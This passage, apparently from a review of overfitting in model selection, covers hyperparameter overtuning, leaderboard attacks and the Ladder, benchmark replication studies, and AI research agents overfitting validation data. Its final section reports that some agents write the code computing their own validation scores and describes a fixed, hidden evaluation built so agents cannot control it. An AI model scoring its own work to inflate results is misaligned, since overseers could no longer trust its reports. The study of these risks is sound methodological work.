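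### How often a search loses its gains

Schneider and colleagues looked at the other kind of harm, a worse choice of configuration. They reanalysed seven large studies that used random or grid search and recorded both a validation score and a test score for the configurations tried. They asked how often a search ends in overtuning, which means that it has replaced an earlier leading configuration with one that is truly worse.

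They measured relative overtuning, the share of a search's largest gain in test performance that was lost by the end. To avoid dividing by a gain near zero, they excluded the 38.5% of searches whose leading configurations never improved test performance by more than 0.001, on a scale where a perfect accuracy or ROC-AUC is 1.

About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. About 10% lost less than a tenth of their gain, and about 20% lost between a tenth and all of it. The last 10% lost their entire gain, and many of those ended up worse than where they started.

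That last group makes up about 6% of all the runs, including those that Schneider and colleagues set aside. The 38.5% shouldn't count as successes, though, because the search achieved almost nothing in those runs. No leading configuration was ever more than a tenth of a percentage point better than the first configuration.

The seven studies behind the pooled figures also differed widely, both in their results and in how many runs they contributed. One of them, a benchmark of small neural networks called FCNet, showed almost no overtuning. In two others, more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15% lost all their gain. How well the 10% figure applies to a new project therefore depends on which of the seven studies the project resembles.

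All these shares are probably a little too high, because Schneider and colleagues had to compare each final leader with the lowest of several noisy test errors.

### The validation–test gap in 14,400 searches

To find out what affects the size of the overstatement, Schneider and colleagues concentrated on one of the seven studies, *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). That study used ten large two-class datasets. For each, it reserved 5,000 examples for final testing and used only 500, 1,000 or 5,000 of the rest for the search.

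They combined these three data sizes with four learners, three metrics and four ways of scoring a configuration:

- The learners were Elastic Net (a linear model that penalises large weights), a small neural network, and two programs for gradient-boosted trees, XGBoost and CatBoost.
- The metrics were accuracy, ROC-AUC and log loss, which punishes confident wrong predictions heavily.
- The scoring methods were a single holdout with an 80/20 division, five such holdouts, 5-fold cross-validation, and five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation.

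They ran every combination ten times on each dataset, for a total of 14,400 searches. Each search tried 500 random configurations. After each search, they retrained the best configuration on all the data the search had used and scored it on the 5,000 reserved examples.

Schneider and colleagues fitted a linear model to the final gap between validation and test performance. The model adds a fixed amount to a baseline for each change of metric, learner, scoring method or data size, and adjusts for dataset and seed. The baseline gap is 3.0 points, for Elastic Net tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single holdout. Switching to CatBoost increases the gap by 2.1 points, to 5.1. Replacing the single holdout with five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation then reduces it by 2.8 points, to about 2.3.

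The table below gives the sums for all four learners. It also gives the sums from a second model, in which Schneider and colleagues estimated test regret, or how far the selected configuration fell short of the best one tried. All figures are percentage points of accuracy for searches on 500 examples, and "5×5" means five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation.

| Learner | Gap, single holdout | Gap, 5×5 | Regret, single holdout | Regret, 5×5 |
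|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic Net | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| XGBoost | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Neural network | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| CatBoost | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

So an engineer who tuned CatBoost with a single holdout and published the validation accuracy would overstate the model's accuracy by about five points, but would lose less than two points by using the chosen model. The true loss is probably smaller, because even with 5,000 test examples, the best of 500 test scores is somewhat inflated, which adds to the measured regret.

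An 80/20 split of 500 examples leaves only 100 for validation. If 500 configurations were equally accurate, at somewhere between 80% and 90%, and made independent mistakes, the best validation score would be roughly 9 to 12 points too high. The fitted gap for CatBoost is about half that, presumably because the real configurations were neither equally accurate nor independent. Retraining on all 500 examples before testing also narrows the gap a little, because the validated model was trained on only 400.

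The sums are averages, so they are only approximate. The model subtracts 2.8 points for five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation, whether the gap started at 3.0 or 5.1. For CatBoost with 5,000 examples and repeated cross-validation, it gives a gap of −0.3 points. Retraining could produce a small negative gap, but so could adding up corrections that overlap.

### A new split for every configuration

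A search normally scores every configuration on the same validation examples. Nagler and colleagues designed their experiment to test a remedy they call reshuffling, which draws a new random split for each configuration. When they tuned for ROC-AUC with a single holdout, reshuffling produced substantially better final models, often about as good as those from ordinary 5-fold cross-validation, which needs five times as many training runs.

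This is surprising, because when configurations share validation examples, some of the noise is common to all their scores and doesn't affect which one is best. In Nagler and colleagues' theory, reshuffling a holdout leaves the noise in each score unchanged but multiplies the covariance between the noise in two scores by the fraction of data used for validation, here 0.2. With less noise in common, the best score should be more inflated.

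For holdout with ROC-AUC, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling made the reported score much less accurate, increasing the validation–test gap by 5.5 points. But it also led to better model choices, reducing test regret by 0.6 points and the odds of overtuning by about 23%.

Similar configurations make similar mistakes, so one fixed split can happen to favor a whole region of mediocre ones. Every configuration in that region then scores better than every configuration near the true optimum, and trying more configurations doesn't help. If each configuration is evaluated on a new split, similar configurations are less likely to be favored together. If there are plenty of good ones, at least one will probably get a favorable split and be selected. Nagler and colleagues describe using new splits as hedging against the catastrophic case.

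Whether the hedge is worth its cost depends on the search:

- It helps when many configurations are nearly as good as the best and luck varies from one part of the search space to another. There is then little to lose by picking a neighbour of the best configuration, and a real danger of ending up in the wrong region.
- It hurts when luck is almost the same for all configurations. A fixed split then moves all the scores up or down together and leaves the ranking nearly intact, so reshuffling only adds noise to the comparison. It is also more likely to hurt when performance falls off steeply away from the best configuration.
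- It makes almost no difference under k-fold cross-validation. Every example serves for validation exactly once per configuration, however one deals out the folds.

Nagler and colleagues confirmed the first two points in simulations with a single hyperparameter, where they could set the steepness and the correlation. In their real searches, reshuffling usually made results worse for log loss on small samples. Their theory assumes that changing a few training examples has little effect on the loss. This tends to fail for log loss, where a single confident mistake can raise the loss sharply. Across all metrics and scoring methods combined, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4%.

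For a single holdout and ROC-AUC, the effect of reshuffling was comparable to that of the choice of search algorithm. Nagler and colleagues also ran two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3. Both beat random search and benefited from reshuffling, but their lead over random search shrank when all three methods used reshuffling.

### Seven classifiers and an untouched half

Even a short search can produce a noticeable bias. Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EASYCLASSIFIER*, describe a program that compares classifiers for researchers who don't write code. To check the scores it reports, they took ten public datasets from fields such as medicine, chemistry and political science and split each in half. They compared seven classifiers with default settings on the first half and used the second half only to measure how well the chosen one performed. They did this for three random splits of each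 dataset, 30 runs in all.

They compared three scores that a researcher might report. The figures are percentage points of balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class.

| Reported score | Average overstatement | Average size of error, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's cross-validation score, preprocessing fitted on all rows | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Winner's cross-validation score, preprocessing fitted inside each fold | 2.5 | 2.9 |
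| Nested cross-validation score | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Avoiding leakage in the preprocessing therefore removed only 0.4 points of the bias, and most of the rest came from reporting the best score from the search. Nested cross-validation removed most of the bias, but the last column shows that a typical score was still 2.3 points too high or too low, so any single score is imprecise. Some of that error comes from the untouched half of the data used to check the scores, because it is a finite sample too.

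One dataset, on low birth weight, raises the average overstatement from 1.8 to 2.5 points. It had only 183 rows before halving, and the winner's cross-validation score was 63.8%, 8.8 points above its 55.0% accuracy on the untouched half. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the two figures agreed to a tenth of a point. Results from a single small dataset are hard to interpret. On the iris flower data, the winner's score was 4.9 points too high, but the nested score was also 3.5 points too high, which suggests that the untouched halves happened to be harder.

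Hassanat and Altarawneh also ran the comparison on 300 rows with random labels, where the true balanced accuracy is 50%. The winner's cross-validation score averaged 55.6%, and the nested score averaged 48.8%. The normal calculation predicts 55.5% for the best of seven equally good, independent classifiers on 150 examples. With only three splits, such close agreement must be partly luck, but the experiment shows that trying seven off-the-shelf classifiers is enough to make noise look like a weak signal.

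### Data size, metric, learner and resampling

The clearest pattern is that the bias shrinks as the data grow. In the 14,400 searches, going from 500 examples to 5,000 reduced the validation–test gap by 2.6 points and nearly halved the odds of overtuning. Deep learning shows a similar pattern. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tried 30 configurations per search. Tuning on the test set added about 0.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images, but between 0.2 and 2.8 points on three language tasks with small datasets.

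The choice of metric also matters, although its effect is hard to isolate in these studies. In the 14,400 searches, the gap was about 2.1 points larger with ROC-AUC than with accuracy, and the odds of overtuning were roughly double. In two of the other studies that Schneider and colleagues reanalysed, searches scored by ROC-AUC also overtuned more than those scored by log loss. But those studies used ROC-AUC for two-class tasks and log loss for tasks with more classes, and theory suggests that a reused test set is harder to overfit when there are many classes, so the difference could come from either the metric or the number of classes.

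The 14,400 searches avoid this problem because all their tasks had two classes. Searches scored by log loss were somewhat more likely to overtune than those scored by accuracy, but when they did, they lost less than half as large a share of the gain. One possible reason is that accuracy on 100 validation examples can only change in steps of one percentage point. Small differences between configurations then don't register, so a configuration needs a larger chance improvement to replace the current best.

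Flexible learners are more prone to overtuning than simple ones. Compared with Elastic Net, the odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, four times for XGBoost and three times for the neural network. The order among flexible learners varies between studies, though. In two of the other studies, gradient-boosted trees were among the most robust learners and neural networks among the least.

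Cawley and Talbot found that tuning more parameters can make a model worse. They gave kernel ridge regression a separate width parameter for each input feature instead of one shared width. The shared width is a special case of the separate ones, so with perfect tuning the flexible version could never do worse. But it was significantly better on only one of the thirteen datasets and significantly worse on most of them. On the heart disease data, which have 13 features, the tuning criterion improved by about 13% while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

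In Schneider and colleagues' model, the odds of overtuning rise steeply over the first hundred or two configurations, peak at around 380 and then dip slightly, so extending an already long search adds little risk. Stopping early brought only a small benefit. A rule that halts a Bayesian search once further improvements look smaller than the noise reduced the relative loss by about a quarter in the searches that overtuned. They suggest that stopping early can also prevent the search from finding configurations that really are better.

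Better resampling had a larger effect but required more computation. Compared with a single holdout, 5-fold cross-validation needs five times as many training runs and reduced the gap by 2.0 points. Five separate holdouts need the same number of runs but reduced it by only 1.7 points, because some examples are never used for validation and others are used more than once. Repeating the 5-fold cross-validation five times needs another fivefold increase in runs, but reduced the gap by only another 0.8 points. Returns diminished even faster for the quality of the chosen configuration, where the first fivefold increase in computation reduced test regret by 0.6 points and the second by less than 0.2.

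## Do rankings survive when many systems are tuned on the same test set?

People usually read a benchmark table to find out which model is best. If every team tunes on the same public test set, all the scores are too high, but their order could still be right, depending on how much tuning inflates each score. When teams choose new candidates in response to earlier scores, the inflation can be far larger than the best-of-many formula gives.

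### Guessing the hidden labels by vote

Suppose someone fixes $K$ classifiers before seeing any scores. Let $s_i$ be the test accuracy of classifier $i$ on $n$ examples and $p_i$ its true accuracy. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for this case:

$$\Pr\big[\,|s_i - p_i| > \varepsilon \text{ for some } i\,\big] \;\le\; 2K e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If we set the right-hand side to 5%, then with at least 95% probability the largest error is at most $\sqrt{\ln(40K)/(2n)}$. With 10,000 test examples, this limit is 1.9 points for 50 classifiers and 3.0 points for a million. Because the limit grows so slowly with $K$, a large search does little harm.

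The bound no longer applies when a classifier depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with a competition participant who knows nothing about the task. The organiser holds $n$ hidden labels, each 0 or 1. The participant submits $K$ lists of random guesses and sees the score of each. About half the lists score above 50% by luck. The participant keeps those and builds a final list by taking their majority vote on each example.

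With 4,000 binary test labels and 1,000 random lists of guesses, about 500 lists will be right on more than half the labels. By a normal approximation, those lists are right on about 50.6% of the labels on average, but their majority vote is right on about 61%. The best single list would score only about 52.6%. On new examples, the majority vote is right half the time.

The excess in this example grows with $\sqrt{K/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log K/n}$. The strategy needs very little adaptivity, since only the final list depends on earlier scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that it resembles selective ensembling, in which a team combines the models that scored well. A team could therefore do a milder version without meaning to cheat.

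### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm called the Ladder to limit this damage on competition leaderboards. It works with losses, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and does the following for each submission:

1. Compute its loss on the hidden labels.
2. If the loss beats the best released so far by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, release it, and record it as the new best.
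3. Otherwise, release the old best again.

In the voting example, most random lists would then receive the same number, so the participant couldn't tell which ones had scored above 50%.

The proof counts the different submissions a participant could make. Each submission depends on the answers so far, so there are at most as many possible submissions as sequences of answers. With full scores, each answer can take $n+1$ values, so there are roughly $(n+1)^K$ sequences. The logarithm of this number replaces $\log K$ in the bound for fixed classifiers, which makes the error roughly $\sqrt{K \log n / n}$. With the Ladder, the released loss can improve only about $1/\eta$ times. A list of when it improved, and to what value, describes the whole sequence, so the logarithm falls to about $(1/\eta)\log(K/\eta)$.

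A larger step reveals less but makes the leaderboard coarser. The best compromise shrinks $\eta$ roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, which keeps the error at most of order $(\log(Kn)/n)^{1/3}$. This guarantee covers only the best score so far, since the participant learns almost nothing about the other submissions. The step size also isn't very practical, because for 4,000 labels $n^{-1/3}$ is about six percentage points, and few entries in a mature competition improve on the leader by that much.

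Blum and Hardt therefore give a version without a fixed step. It releases a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions on the same examples. They describe this use of a significance test as heuristic, because the usual theory assumes that submissions don't depend on earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt simulated the voting attack on 4,000 labels and held back another 8,000. The attack strongly inflated the score under the rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, much too fine to hide the lucky lists. The attack inflated the Ladder's score only slightly, even after Blum and Hardt adapted it to exploit the Ladder.

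They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real Kaggle competition on photo quality. The resulting ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and only the sixth and eighth places differed in the final top ten. This shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not that it was needed, because the competition had little overfitting to begin with. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the top one.

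The protection has limits. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting of the leaderboard when the sample is small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several criteria and let users weight them as they like. The test set size needed to handle adaptive submissions then grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to order $\sqrt{K}$ when there are many. The paper demonstrates the problem with deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks and leaves open how often it occurs in ordinary development.

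### New images for old benchmarks

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test sets for almost a decade, and nobody knew how much of the apparent progress was real. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 new images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. They matched CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete. All 30 published models they tested were less accurate on the new images, with widely used architectures falling from about 93% to about 85%, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

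A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did the same for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on 10,000 newly gathered images. For an enlarged set of CIFAR-10 models, it fell by 3 to 15 points.

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the old test set, $a'$ its accuracy on the new one, and $p$ and $p'$ its true accuracies on unlimited data of the old and new kinds. Then

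$$a - a' = (a - p) + (p - p') + (p' - a').$$

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the inflation from years of tuning on the old test set. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder. The third is sampling error, which is unlikely to exceed one point with 10,000 new images.

For a single model, there's no way to separate the first two brackets. Recht and colleagues separated them by comparing many models. Later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the test set, so if adaptivity explained the drop, their advantage over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images. Instead it grew. The fitted lines were

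$$a' = 1.69\,a - 72.7\% \quad\text{(CIFAR-10)}, \qquad a' = 1.11\,a - 20.2\% \quad\text{(ImageNet)},$$

so a model one point better on the old CIFAR-10 test set was about 1.7 points better on the new one.

The slope is steep partly because of the scale used to measure accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose more in relative terms, nearly tripling from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of random features, a simple older method, didn't quite double, from 14.4% to 26.9%. Recht and colleagues found that a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the corresponding point on a normal curve, fits the data better. On that scale, both models dropped by 0.45. One would expect equal drops if the new images were simply harder for every model, and they still give no sign that later progress was illusory.

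Recht and colleagues also found direct evidence that small choices in building a test set can matter this much. For ImageNet, online workers had selected the images that showed a given class, and the team recorded what share of workers picked each one. The team then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that best matched the original in how often workers picked the images, but rose by 2.1 points on the set with the most frequently picked images.

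Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out adaptive overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the ranking.

The ranking was also only broadly stable. In the 2018 study, the top five models were within 0.2 points of each other on the old test set, and the fifth moved up to second on the new images. Another model fell from seventh to eleventh. On ImageNet, the old leader came third and the old fourth-placed model came first, although both scored 72.2% to one decimal place. Test sets of this size are too small to rank such closely matched models reliably. The results do show that ten years of progress in image classification was real, but not that the top model on the old test set was the best.

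### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison, because it usually splits each hidden test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, and the private scores decide the winner after the deadline. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

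Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, average public and private accuracy differed by no more than two points, and either was about as likely to be higher. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set differed systematically. Another had about 4,000 test examples from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

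An average over all submissions could hide overfitting at the top, so they also examined the best tenth by public score in the four largest competitions. Public and private scores agreed closely in two of these, and private scores were slightly higher in a third. In the fourth, which predicted insurance purchases, public scores were about one point higher than private scores. That competition had about 60,000 public examples and 139,000 private ones, so the sampling error in the difference is only about a quarter of a point, and the gap is probably not due to chance. But the competition received 24,532 submissions, and a one-point gap is far smaller than the worst-case bound for that many.

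Roelofs and colleagues then calculated, for each submission, how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Unusually large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top tenth of submissions, and least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptation would produce this pattern, but so would selection alone, because a submission is more likely to be in the top tenth if the public examples happened to suit it.

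They chose not to study changes in rank. When hundreds of teams have nearly the same score, a little noise can move a team many places without any overfitting. But at least one team did lose its lead through overfitting. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard in a contest to detect Higgs bosons finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its results had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data. In the same contest, a resampling analysis found that the winner's first place was secure but that second and third could have swapped.

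### Why reuse did so little damage

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Nobody has to enforce the rule, as long as researchers ignore the exact scores of failed attempts.

Another reason is that the models tend to make mistakes on the same images. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on an image. The average was 85%, whereas models of the same accuracy with independent mistakes would agree on 62%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Under the formula for equally correlated scores, a correlation that high reduces the best score's excess by more than a third. Agreement was also high among models found by automated searches on CIFAR-10.

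Mania and colleagues calculated the effect of similarity for models with 75.6% accuracy and a test set of 50,000 images. The standard bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that 257,397 such models would all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number. However, this calculation is for models fixed in advance, and ImageNet's test set was already large enough for those. They also prove that similarity can help when researchers choose models based on earlier test scores, if all the models they might have tried are close to a fairly small set. They didn't measure whether real research meets that condition.

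Many classes also make a test set harder to exploit. In the two-class voting example, a list that scores above chance reveals something about every label, but with 1,000 classes, learning that a guess is probably wrong still leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with $m$ classes and a moderate number of submissions $K$, the excess is at most of order $\sqrt{K \log n/(mn)}$. An attacker therefore needs at least about $m$ times as many submissions, up to logarithmic factors, to achieve the same bias. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible for a given number of classes.

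These results assume that the attacker initially knows nothing about the labels. A real attacker would start from a good model, which may narrow an image down to two plausible classes. Feldman and colleagues built such an attack on ImageNet's 50,000 images, using a standard model with about 75% accuracy. The attack concentrated on the images where the model was least confident and chose only among the model's top few guesses. Their best attack inflated accuracy by about three points with 5,000 submissions, whereas the voting attack would gain about seven points with the same number on 50,000 two-class labels. But the number of classes can't fully explain the limited overfitting, because Kaggle's two-class competitions showed little overfitting either.

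Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) argue in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that successful strategies are short to describe because they mostly combine familiar choices of architecture, optimiser and settings. The number of short descriptions then replaces $K$ in the bound for fixed classifiers, no matter how many scores the researcher saw. They tested this on AI research agents.

These explanations can all be true at once, and we can't tell from the benchmark studies how much each contributes. Most of the explanations depend on researchers working as they normally do, so they wouldn't hold if someone set out to exploit the test set. A large number of classes slows such an attack but doesn't prevent it.

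### Test-tuning every model

The studies of old benchmarks had to infer the effect of tuning from other people's scores, but Fregonara and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a simplified set of handwritten digits), and three text tasks. The text tasks were to judge whether one passage implies another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

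For each architecture, they ran 30 searches of 30 random configurations each, with a new split for every search. They drew the training set from the full pool with replacement and divided the remaining examples equally between validation and test. From the 30 models trained in each search, they picked one winner by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared their test accuracies.

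This design measures optimism directly. The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same pool, so the configurations selected on each are equally good on average. Any average difference in their test scores is therefore inflation from selecting on the test set.

The "tuned alone" column below shows how many of the eight architectures overtook at least one other when Fregonara and colleagues tuned only that architecture on the test set and the rest on the validation set. The next column shows how many did so when all eight were tuned on the test set. Both columns use accuracies averaged over the 30 searches.

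| Benchmark | Test examples | Points added by test-tuning | Overtook a rival, tuned alone | Overtook a rival, all tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 4 | 1 |

In total, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival when they alone were test-tuned, but only 2 did when every model was. On RTE, for example, the language model RoBERTa led DeBERTa by 73.6% to 73.1%. Test-tuning only DeBERTa raised its score to 74.7% and put it first. Test-tuning RoBERTa as well raised its score to 74.9% and restored the original order. When all the models were test-tuned, the top model on each of the five benchmarks stayed the same.

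The inflation was well below what 30 equally good, independent configurations would give, about 4 points on RTE and 0.5 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test set gained nothing in 48% of searches, almost always because both rules had picked the same configuration.

Fregonara and colleagues also tested the models they had selected on CIFAR-10 on the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.2% and the test-tuned ones 86.1%, so test-tuning no longer gave an advantage. Both figures are nearly eight points below the same models' scores on CIFAR-10 itself. Choosing among 30 configurations on the test set had added only about 0.1 points, so it can't explain a drop of that size.

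The same experiment provides a rough check for the uniform inflation that Recht and colleagues couldn't rule out. About five sixths of the test images in these new splits came from CIFAR-10's original training set, so earlier researchers hadn't used them for testing. If years of tuning had fitted architectures to the official test images, they should do worse on the new splits. But the three ResNets and the VGG network that appear in both studies scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on the new splits than on the official test set. Differences in training could hide a small effect, but probably not one of eight points.

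### What stable rankings depend on

Suppose model A is truly ahead of model B by a margin $g$, and test-tuning inflates their scores by $I_A$ and $I_B$. On average, A stays ahead as long as

$$g > I_B - I_A.$$

The ranking can therefore survive large inflation, as long as the inflation is similar for both models or the margin between them is large.

In the experiment, the inflation varied by model. On RTE, the weakest model gained 2.8 points and the strongest 1.3, but the weakest was too far behind for this to change its rank. The two swaps happened between models with close scores. On MRPC, two models were 0.30 points apart, and the lower one gained 0.33 points more from test-tuning. On CoLA, the margin was 0.14 points, and the lower model gained about 0.5 points more. In both pairs, the validation-tuned accuracies were too close to tell which model was better.

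CIFAR-10 adds little to the case for stable rankings, as Fregonara and colleagues recognise. Most of the models tested on it were so far apart that the order rarely changed even when one was given an unfair tuning advantage, and the only model to overtake a rival had been 0.03 points behind. The results therefore can't show that fair tuning is what keeps the ranking stable.

The rankings in the table are also based on averages over 30 splits, whereas a typical paper reports one. Within a single split, tuning all eight models on the test set reversed the order of between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 model pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. Two validation-tuned rankings from different splits disagreed on more pairs, between 2.5 and 7.2. With only one split, the choice of split therefore affects the ranking more than whether all the models were tuned on the test set.

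Fregonara and colleagues make a similar comparison for the scores themselves. In 35 of 40 cases, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score across runs. The inflation still matters, because averaging over more runs reduces noise but not bias. For RoBERTa on RTE, the inflation was 1.3 points and the standard deviation was 1.9. The average of 30 runs has a standard error of only 0.3 points but is still inflated by 1.3.

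The experiment also gave every model the same search budget. With unequal budgets, a team that tried 1,000 configurations would appear to lead a team that tried 10 by about 1.6 points on a test set of 1,000 images, even if every configuration were 90% accurate.

Fregonara and colleagues used random search because it matches the test-tuning they found in published code, and they warn that Bayesian optimisation or tuning by hand could produce larger gaps. If one team used random search and another kept refining whatever had scored well, their scores could be inflated by different amounts even with equal budgets. The experiment also didn't cover regression, where they cite a suggestion that overfitting may be worse.

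Published tables seldom meet these conditions. The organisers of ImageNet and GLUE (which includes the three text tasks) withheld the official test labels, so many researchers tune and report on the public validation set. Fregonara and colleagues found this practice in widely used code. PyTorch's official ImageNet example checks accuracy on that set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version of the model. The code for three well-known image models labels the validation set "test". RoBERTa's developers chose the best version of their model on GLUE's validation data and reported its score on the same data.

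A team that tunes on separate data and then compares its result with scores tuned on the test set has the same kind of disadvantage as the validation-tuned rivals in the experiment. This disadvantage can matter in practice. In Koleiev and colleagues' audit of drug-property leaderboards, deliberately tuning a model on the test set was enough to lift it into the top ranks.

Fregonara and colleagues suggest that a team in this position could also tune its own model on the test set and say so. The comparison would then be fairer, although both scores would be too high. But their evidence supports this only if both models were tuned with similar searches. A team that copies a rival's score from an old paper would need to know how many configurations the rival tried and how it chose them, or rerun the rival's search.

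## Do AI research agents overfit the data they search on?

An AI research agent is a language model that edits training code, runs it, reads the validation score and decides what to try next, sometimes hundreds of times in a row. Every decision can depend on the same validation examples. Researchers reused public benchmarks for years with little harm to the rankings, but an agent can run far more experiments than a person can.

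*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 100 steps each on 18 research tasks. The simplest agent kept a change to the code only if the validation score improved. Others kept a tree or a population of programs and developed several at once. At the end, the benchmark ran the program with the best validation score once on a test set that the agent had never seen.

An AI research agent's search resembles protocol B, but it is much less restricted than a search over 50 configurations. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that an agent's hypotheses, code and data can all change in response to the same validation signal. In some systems, the agent also writes the code that computes its validation score.

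In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the validation and test improvements of the chosen programs differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average, depending on the agent. The test improvements averaged 0.13 to 0.19 on the same scale, so the difference was 13% to 30% of the gain. But Zou and colleagues averaged the absolute differences, so ordinary sampling error raises the average just as optimism does. These averages therefore put an upper limit on how much the agents overfitted, but they don't establish that any overfitting occurred.

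### Choosing the final submission by test score

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) looked for overfitting in MLE-bench, a benchmark built from old Kaggle competitions. An agent wins a medal if its test score would have placed it high enough on the human leaderboard. They used 22 of the 75 competitions and gave each agent 24 hours. The agents scored their programs by 5-fold cross-validation and submitted the best-scoring one.

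The agent AIDE seemed to improve throughout the 24 hours when judged by its own validation scores, but its medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly.

To measure how much agents lose by relying on validation scores, Toledo and colleagues left the searches unchanged but picked each final submission by its test score. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, because the searches had found better programs than the ones the agents submitted. When test scores also guided the search, medal rates were 9.4 to 16.6 points higher than under the ordinary procedure. Picking the final submission by test score was enough to achieve all of that gain for two of the four agents and more than 60% of it for the other two.

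The 9 to 13 points measure the loss from imperfect selection (test regret), not how optimistic a reported score is. No real entrant could recover this loss by selecting on test scores, because the test labels are hidden until the competition ends.

Even a perfect selection rule would probably recover less, because picking the best of many test scores is protocol A, and so some of the extra medals go to programs that were lucky on the test set.

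*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) measured the same kind of gap with newer models. It used percentile rank, the percentage of human entries that an agent beats. When an agent started afresh on every attempt and submitted the one with the best validation score, that submission ranked 6.8 points below the attempt with the best test score. The gap was only 1.9 points for an agent that worked in one long session. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the long session reused its validation code across attempts, which made the scores easier to compare.

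Running more agents made it harder to choose which program to submit. On 14 tasks, a single agent's submissions averaged 66.5, while its best programs by test score averaged 69.3. With three agents working in parallel, the best programs rose to 71.8 but the submissions only to 67.8. When the three could also send each other messages, their submissions fell to 58.9, although their best programs still reached 68.6. Extra programs are of little use to an agent that can't tell which ones are good, and some of the rise from 69.3 to 71.8 is presumably luck from having more test scores to choose from.

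### Fixed, hidden search data

Some of the same researchers then built an agent that couldn't control its own evaluation. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, divided each competition's labelled data once, before the search began:

- The agent trained its models on 80% of the data.
- A separate program scored every candidate on another 10%, the search data. The agent saw the score but not the labels.
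- The last 10%, the selection data, decided which candidate to submit. Neither the agent nor the search used these scores.

They compared this protocol with the earlier practice, in which agents choose their own validation method, make new splits as they go and report their own scores. They ran both versions three times on each of 30 competitions. The table gives mean percentile ranks on the test data.

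| | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |
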